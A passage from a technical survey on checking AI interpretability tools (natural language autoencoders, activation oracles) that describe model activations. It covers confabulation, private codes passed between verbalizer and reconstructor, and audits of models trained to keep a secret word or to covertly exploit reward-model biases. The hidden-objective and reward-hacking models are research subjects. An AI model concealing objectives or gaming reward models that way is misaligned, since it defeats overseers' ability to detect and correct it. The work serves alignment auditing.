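| LatentQA | Free-text answers | Questions and answers written by GPT | Anything nobody asks about | Guesses learned from answers the activation didn't contain |
| Activation oracle | Free-text answers | Known answers and surrounding text | Anything nobody asks about | Cues in the question, paraphrase of nearby text, the oracle's own reasoning |
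| Predictive concept decoder | Free-text answers based on 16 concepts per token | Following text, then assumptions about users | Whatever the 16 concepts leave out | The concept labels and the decoder's own inferences |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free text | Claude's summaries, then reconstruction | Other layers, and details that barely affect reconstruction | Claims that don't affect reconstruction, false claims that help it, and the verbalizer's own inferences |

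## Round-trip tests: rebuilding the activation from its description

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) lets developers score the descriptions of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that FVE is typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 in their NLAs for three Claude models. The descriptions must therefore contain a good deal of information about the activations. Several groups have since tested whether the statements in such descriptions are true, mostly by comparing them with the text the target model was reading.

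### What a high score shows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should encode, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on text classification. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. FVE may therefore be a fair guide to progress within one training run, but a poor way to rank translators for different models.

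A high score does show that descriptions identify their activations. Chalnev used a similar translator to describe 1,000 activations, rebuilt each one from its description and looked for the closest original, which was the right one 95.7% of the time. But on arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, none of the same translator's 50 descriptions gave the right answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the activations with perfect accuracy.

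Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap in two NLAs that Anthropic had released, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a generator wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two details changed. Readers, some of them language models, tried to pick out the right account using only the NLA's description. A score of 0% meant a reader did no better than with descriptions of other conversations, and 100% meant it ranked the accounts perfectly. For Qwen, readers scored 58% to 74% at telling which conversation an account belonged to. At telling a true account from its altered versions, a language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Such descriptions can probably identify a conversation, but they are much less reliable about its details.

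### Searching for private codes

A translator can also score well by using a code that only its reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French all lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden codes.

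Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the description into two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. The researchers expected both drops, because both rewrites remove information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the second drop suggests that the reconstructor uses information from false claims.

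Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In these tests, a reconstruction scores 0 if it resembles its activation no more than it resembles unrelated ones, and 1 if it is perfect.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
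| Hide content words | 0.04 |

Replacing words with synonyms should destroy any information hidden in the verbalizer's exact wording. Most of the score survived the replacement, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

These tests would miss descriptions that consistently swap "thick" and "thin", because paraphrasing "thin-coated dog" as "a dog with sparse fur" keeps the false meaning. To detect such a swap, a researcher needs the true answers and a second reconstructor that has not learned it.

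Dingeto had both in a synthetic setting. A small transformer learned from 120,000 stories, all built from one template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from the point after the object but before the activity, so the activation couldn't contain the last two items. One description scored 0.94, although only one of its five claims was true:

| Item | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when Dingeto changed the claim |
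|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended much more on three false words than on the true one. It depended most on "paint", which couldn't describe the activity in the story because the model had not reached that part yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor were using the word to pass on other information.

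Codes like this appeared in all five runs of standard training, three with these stories and two with a more varied set about a marketplace. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. Changing a claim in a coded position noticeably lowered the score in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims that had mattered for the first reconstructor still mattered for the second, so the second wasn't simply worse at reconstruction. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model to keep the relevant facts easy to read.

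Evidence of private codes in released NLAs is weaker. Denamganaï ran Anthropic's descriptions through a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs. For Qwen, this reconstructor separated true accounts from false ones at least as well as the original did. For Gemma, the original did better when the accounts kept their exact wording, which suggests that its NLA had developed some private conventions. But even with the original reconstructor, neither NLA's descriptions helped much in telling true accounts from false ones, so private codes don't explain most of the problem in these NLAs. They may be more common in Dingeto's synthetic setting because every description there fills the same few positions from a short list of words, which makes it easy to give a word a new use.

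### How many claims fit the text

A confabulation is a claim that is false or has no support. To measure how common these are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims, then judge how specific each one was and whether the text supported it. For a text about Korean historical records, "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, the mention of a man named Jungjong is a claim about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who later tested how the warm start affects NLAs, put the share of supported claims at 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

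Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated three qualities that a single score can blur together. They gave each one to a separate judge, which saw only what it needed:

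- The utility judge reads a description and answers questions about the text, picks the text's real continuation from ten options, or predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
- The source-support judge compares each claim in the description with the text.
- The writing judge reads only the description and counts unclear wording, contradictions and filler.

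All three judges were the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows its verdicts on four NLAs that Anthropic released. The figures for predicted responses are F1 scores, which combine how many cases of each response the judge found with how often its predictions were right.

| Target model | Questions about the text | Real continuation | Model's response | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Share of the description in such claims |
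|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Descriptions can be useful even though at least three quarters of their claims fail the check. In one example, the text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The NLA for Qwen produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" for the real name. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is revealing somebody's real name, which is enough to pick the right continuation from ten.

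The descriptions also contain more than the topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge could only guess. With the right description, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of 60% to 67% after the warm start, and 68% to 82% late in training. The description of the other text shifted the judge's answers even more, but toward the wrong one.

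The text is an imperfect standard for all of these checks because the translator is supposed to describe the activation, not the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count it as an error when a description mentions "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" and the text doesn't. But this is the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals, and a model reading about Korean historical records might well have represented it. A claim can also be true of the text but absent from the activation, if the translator guessed it. Still, a model has little reason to represent three false surnames for Jonn Hart, so most errors of that kind probably come from the translator.

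### Which claims affect the score

If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should gradually remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they do by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were noisy, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

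Šekrst and Geld doubt that the reconstructor responds to truth at all. They argue that a score measuring truth would be the same for all false claims, however close they were to the subject. A score measuring closeness would produce exactly the order that the researchers found, because true claims are usually closest to the text. One of Dingeto's experiments, on a small language model, supports this reading. Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with the false word that kept the score highest. This lowered the score about 87% less than a random false word did. Picking the highest-scoring of many descriptions could therefore easily produce a false one.

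Dingeto also measured how many claims matter individually. An editing model changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, leaving everything else alone. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02. An earlier editing model had often altered surrounding words too, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times as high.

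The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the score can miss a claim that the activation encodes. In a control experiment, the score picked out a topic known to be encoded in the activation only 28% of the time. The real share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

Dingeto considers a comparison with probes more reliable. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%. This suggests that many specific facts are missing from the activation, or at least hard to read from it, and that the verbalizer guesses them. In two attempts to reward the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction, the reward rose mainly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement.

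Another experiment seems to contradict this result. A developer who trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions with others of the same kind, and FVE fell by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the original specifics were false, so much of the information used to rebuild the activation came from false details.

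The two results are compatible. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the rest of the description could make up for the change, whereas the developer changed every specific detail at once. Names also carry information about the subject. One replacement turned "Bing Maps" into "Stripe Payment", which changes the topic from maps to payments. Even a wrong surname can still indicate to the reconstructor that the text has just introduced a person.

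### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested whether an NLA needs a truthful warm start to reach a high score. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. The runs differed only in the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. With ordinary summaries, FVE reached 0.70.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line borrowed from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and an identical sentence in every description used up some of them without helping the reconstructor.

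They then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its summaries, where it would be harder to separate from the useful content. One summary compared a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end, two in 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

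Given these results, training will probably remove opinions or habits in Claude's summaries that have nothing to do with the activation. It may not remove false claims that vary with the text, because a reconstructor can learn to use them to rebuild the activation.

Zhang and Turner used such claims in their third experiment, telling Claude to identify each text's important features and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers later had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, not if it merely looks right to a reader.

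| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended with almost the same FVE as the other NLA, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. An auditor who saw only the two final scores would have almost no reason to prefer either one, though the other NLA made about ten times as many true claims. According to Zhang and Turner, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of only 0.61 but made far more true claims than either of theirs.

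Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to lie, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs barely affected it. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, and the resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67.

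The second explanation is that the false claims are related to the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. They might share the text's general theme or carry subtler signals. Language models can pass on preferences through apparently unrelated data. For example, a model that learns from another model's favourite numbers can also pick up its favourite animal. Claude's falsehoods may similarly vary with the text in patterns that a reconstructor can use.

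The side experiment supports the first explanation, since the last paragraph alone achieved most of the score. The 99.3% figure may therefore exaggerate how little true information the descriptions contained, because a judge can mark a claim false even though it quotes the right last word. But the second explanation could also be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. They also used only one small model and a fifth of the usual data. Larger models may do better, judging by the figures for Opus 4.6.

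### Flat or rising?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in Zhang and Turner's ordinary run, the share of claims that did not fit the text rose from 79% to 92%. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus, another open model, their measures of unsupported content rose by up to 11 percentage points between the end of the warm start and late in training.

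Lek and colleagues also report strong correlations between FVE and a "confabulation index" (0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus). The index averages two ratios, one for unsupported claims and one for writing defects, so the correlations partly reflect worse writing. The measurements also come from successive points in the same training runs, and two quantities that both rise over time will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

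The disagreement may come from the models, since the flat rate was found in Claude models and the increases in open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A larger verbalizer may be better at turning an activation into correct statements, and so rely less on false ones. The groups also used different judges, texts and warm-start summaries. Nobody has run the same judge on training checkpoints from both kinds of model, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. Until someone does, it is safer to assume an increase for small open models.

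None of the three groups found that standard training makes claims more accurate as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might, because deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But training also rewards false claims that help the reconstructor.

### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues identified a further weakness in the standard reward, which is that it can give no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with the coordinates (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The reconstructor reads a description and must answer with a single arrow u of length one. For an activation h, also of length one, the squared error is

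‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u.

If several activations fit a description, the best reconstruction points in the direction of their average, μ. Its average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ.

| Description | Activations that fit | Their average | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
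| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But "horizontal" gets no reward, because right and left cancel out. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. This reward therefore doesn't train a verbalizer to write "horizontal", even when that is all that can be determined from the activation. Writing "right or up" instead would be wrong half of the time but score the same on average.

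In Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is about as close to "up" as to "right". With noise of the size used in their example, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0), the error falls to less than 0.01, and the description earns a reward for the information it adds.

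The right amount of noise is hard to choose in advance. With very little noise, the reconstructor can see the activation anyway and doesn't need the description. With nothing but noise, the task turns back into the original one. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a wide range of noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ.

Here x_λ is the activation h mixed with random noise ε, and λ measures how strong the activation is compared with the noise. The reconstructor uses x_λ and the description z to estimate the noise as ε̂, and E is the average over many random draws. A higher R means the description made the activation easier to recover. R also gives a lower bound, up to a constant, on the log-probability of the activation given the description.

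Lek and colleagues compared this reward with the standard one on three models.

| Target model | Reward | Questions about the text | Model's response | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
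| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones, with fewer unsupported claims and writing defects on all three models. Still, more than 60% of its claims failed the check. It is unclear why the new reward helps. It measures how well a description predicts an activation, so false wording can still earn a reward, as the researchers acknowledge. They add that technical differences between the runs make it hard to credit the improvement to the reward alone.

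A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. The developer of the Qwen3.6-27B NLA added a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the text. This share rose from 12% to 42% over 800 further training steps, while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so false details were not necessary for that level of reconstruction. But the term only checks for exact matches, so a verbalizer could earn the reward by repeating the right name in a false sentence. It also does not cover claims without names or numbers.

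In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) present AVPO, a system that tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation instead of describing the activation freely. A separate language model then answers questions about the reconstructed text. AVPO recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest alternative. Anyone can inspect the reconstructed text, so it is easier to see where an answer came from. But even a perfect reconstruction of what the model read would not show how the model interpreted it.

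### Claims about the model's own reasoning

Checking a description against the input text does not test its claims about the model's own reasoning, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from their figures, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their confabulation results apply only to claims about the input. The audits therefore provide some evidence about whether descriptions are true of the activation, using the text as a proxy, but they do not test whether descriptions are faithful to the computation.

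Šekrst and Geld propose that developers publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims they can't. This is a sensible warning, but the first rate isn't necessarily a lower bound on the second. Many of the measured errors are wrong names and invented quotations, which are details that are hard to recover from a single activation. A claim like "the model suspects a test" is more like a theme, and the verbalizer gets themes right more often. But the verbalizer first learned to write about a model's thinking from Claude's guesses, so it may produce a standard account of what models think regardless of what the activation contains. The error rate for claims about reasoning could therefore be lower or higher than the rate for claims about the text, and no reconstruction score can show which.

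## Tests against the input text alone and against planted secrets

A description can be true without adding anything to the input text. If a model is processing a text about Korean history and the translator outputs "Korean history", anyone who has the text knew that already. Researchers use two controls to find out where a translator's information comes from. In one, they put the same question to a reader that sees only the input text. In the other, they plant a fact in the target model, keep it out of the text, and check whether the translator finds it. Both controls test whether a description is true of the model's internal state, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is true of the computation.

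### A reader that sees only the text

Earlier interpretability tools needed similar controls. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced "control tasks" for probes, which involve training the same kind of probe on random labels. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce readable features even when the language model has random weights, and that automatic scoring rates these features about as highly as those from a trained model. A random network has learned nothing, so the features must reflect patterns in the text that remain after random processing.

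The same worry applies to translators that write free text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, which read a single activation, and a LatentQA decoder, which read the activations of the whole input. The questions, such as which currency a country uses, came from earlier studies. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model only the text and the question. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

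| Question | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 32% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 28% | 43% | 42% |
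| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% | 64% |

On average, the text-only reader tied with the LatentQA decoder. It easily beat Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes got one attempt per layer of the model and received credit if any attempt was right. With Ministral 8B, another open model, the text-only reader scored 68%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

The last column comes from a text inversion experiment. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which answered as well as the LatentQA decoder did. So the decoder could also be recovering the text and then answering from general knowledge. Inversion worked less well from a single activation, where the best version answered about 30% of the questions.

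These results show only that the benchmark can't rule out that the decoder works this way, not that it does. Some tests of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tasks they used to track their NLAs' progress. They use those tasks to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that an NLA reveals anything that can't be inferred from the text.

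### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

A test for privileged information needs questions that can't be answered from the input text alone. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained a target model on their biographies. The input contained a person's name but not the answer. The verbalizer was not trained on the biographies, so it could get the answer right only by using the target model's activations or by guessing.

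The data came in three versions. In the first, the facts matched what one might guess from the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so the name no longer helped. In the third, they also invented the answers, such as the names of the foods. The percentages are averages over the six kinds of fact.

| Facts learned by the target model | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
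|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder's score collapsed once names no longer hinted at the answers. When it read a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It seems to have guessed from stereotypes about the names. Patchscopes kept some of its score on sports and board games, but Li and colleagues suspect this was luck, since these categories have few common answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

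The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. To answer correctly, a verbalizer would have to produce a made-up word it had never seen. It might fail because it doesn't use the activation, or because it has no word for what the activation represents. The second possibility is a small-scale version of the problem Kim and Hewitt raise about machine concepts.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the invented world too, using a version with at most ten possible answers per category. The average rose to 24% for the LatentQA decoder and 35% for Patchscopes. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target model had not, so a faithful translator should have found nothing. The averages were 27% and 37%, at least as high as when the target model had learned the facts. The verbalizers were evidently recognising names and answering from what they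 had learned in training, or guessing from the short list of possible answers.

This result is serious for anyone who trains a verbalizer from a copy of the target model, as most developers do. The copy shares the target's knowledge, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of the two supplied it. But the experiments used models with eight billion parameters and two early methods. The facts may also have been hard to read from the activations by any method, since a linear probe averaged only 25%.

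Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles, which train on a wider range of tasks than the LatentQA decoder. The original data weren't public, so they had to build their own version, with 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people. Their oracles had trained only on the original models and had never seen the invented facts. For the three open models, accuracy was about 5% with an untrained reader and about 14% with a fully trained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference.

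An accuracy of 14% is low, but the target models were inconsistent. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The improvement suggests that oracles extract some information from the activations, though part of it may come from training that makes an oracle better at giving short, plausible guesses. Testing the trained oracle on the original model, which never learned the facts, would make the evidence more convincing.

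Oracle developers have also started to design training data with text inversion in mind. *Building better activation oracles* argues that the LatentQA questions often reward guessing. It replaces them with questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second half. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text, because the model may already be planning what comes next. The resulting oracle gives more specific answers.

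### A case where descriptions beat the text

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They looked for things that a model might infer while predicting text but has not learned to report when asked. They chose three:

- The age group of a blog's author, from 901 posts.
- The period in which someone wrote a passage of prose, from 996 excerpts dating from 1700 to 1920.
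- The native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays by speakers of nine languages.

The test excluded documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B was asked each question in 32 wordings. In one condition it read the document, and in the other it read only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight random points in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the document.

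In Li and colleagues' experiments, the text-only reader did as well as the verbalizers. Here, the same model did worse when given the complete text than when given descriptions of its own internal activity while reading that text. If the descriptions only repeated parts of the document, they should not have been more useful than the document itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the documents directly. So the descriptions contained information that Qwen couldn't report, but that a better reader could get from the text without Qwen's activations. Bazzani and Mossing say that the test works only for models of roughly Qwen's ability, and that stronger models need different questions.

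The verbalizer could also have gained some of its skill during training. Its warm start used summaries in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, named the features of each text that matter most for predicting what follows. These summaries may have taught the verbalizer to mention a text's period or a writer's background whenever it could guess them. Qwen also received eight descriptions for each chosen point, or between 32 and 64 per document, so it had many separate guesses to combine. A useful control would train a copy of Qwen on the same summaries but have it read the text instead of the activations. If its descriptions helped just as much, the advantage would come from the training, not the activations.

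### Models with a secret word

Planted secrets avoid part of this difficulty because no reader, however capable, can find the answer in the text. The most common test resembles the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. Another model wrote the training conversations, which contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word, so each copy had to infer its word from the hints. Each copy also learned not to confirm the word even if a user guessed it.

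The researchers then tried to extract the words. The first column of figures is the share of models whose word a method found at least once in ten tries, and the second is the share of all tries that succeeded.

| Method | At least once in ten | All tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Asking with prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens | 35% | 16.5% |
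| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 12% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

Both tools that read activations did better than direct questions, but a model that simply played the game did better still. By Li and colleagues' definition, then, the word isn't privileged information when the model is giving hints. Cywiński and colleagues reply that a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it. That is a fair point, so a good test should use activations from text without hints.

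Karvonen and colleagues prompted a model to reveal a secret word, and its replies were uninformative. Their activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads activations. In a second test, the model followed a hidden instruction it had received in encoded form, and the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The oracle had never trained on activations from a model with a secret.

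NLAs can find secret words too. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four open models, one with the secret word "moon", one with "ship" and one with "snow". They gave the three copies the same prompt, which contained none of these words, and translated the activations with an NLA for the original model. The copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of the prompt's tokens, compared with no more than 2.8% for the secret word of another copy.

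Text inversion can't explain this result, because all three copies read the same text. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same verbalizer described all three copies and had learned none of the secrets. The difference must come from the activations. This comparison is simpler and more convincing than most of the others, and researchers could use it for any planted fact.

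*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training oracles on activations from secret-word models can give them blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better at finding secrets. An auditor who used such an oracle could take its failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept was absent.

### Subtracting the original model

Auditors often want to know what a round of further training, called fine-tuning, has changed in a model. One way is to run the same text through the model before and after and subtract:

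Δ = h_after − h_before,

where h_before and h_after are the activations at the same layer and token. Much of what the two models have in common, including most of the information about the text, should cancel out. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether an NLA can describe what remains.

An NLA is trained only on whole activations, so it might not be able to interpret a difference between activations. The researchers first checked this with word analogies. They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and looked for "queen" in the description. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions included the right word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The right word was even more likely to appear when the description contained neither of the added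 words, so the verbalizer wasn't just producing words associated with the inputs.

The researchers then tested 20 secret-word versions of each of four open models, using harmless prompts such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Descriptions of the differences named the secret word for most of the models. The most useful tokens were those before the user's message, such as the markers that open a conversation. A language model processes text from left to right, so activations at these tokens can't depend on the user's message. An auditor could therefore find the secret without designing a prompt or having the model generate any text.

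They also counted how often the descriptions for each model mentioned the other models' secrets. Most secret words appeared mainly in descriptions of the model they belonged to, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned "book" for nearly every model, and "song" fairly often. Without this control, the model whose secret was "book" would have seemed to be one of the method's best results.

Further training helped one of two NLAs much more than the other. The researchers kept the usual reward for reconstruction and added a bonus when a description contained the right word. They trained on six of the secret-word models and a larger set of analogies. On seven held-out models, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B named the secret in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, while mentions of other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. The NLA for Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and it still failed to find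 the words it had almost never found before.

The method did less well when the planted change was a tendency instead of a word. Three versions of Qwen had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out what each had learned, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, an older combination of simple tools that needs no training. An agent that could only send prompts to the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions typically began with the genre of the text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the financial advice only in passing, so the agent mistook the genre for the main finding.

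### An auditing game with a hidden objective

A secret word is easy to recognise once it appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a harder target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had first trained it on fake documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Two examples were higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

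The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had marked 22 by hand and adjusted the grading rules until its grades matched theirs.

Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

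Access to training data changed the picture:

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable benefit |
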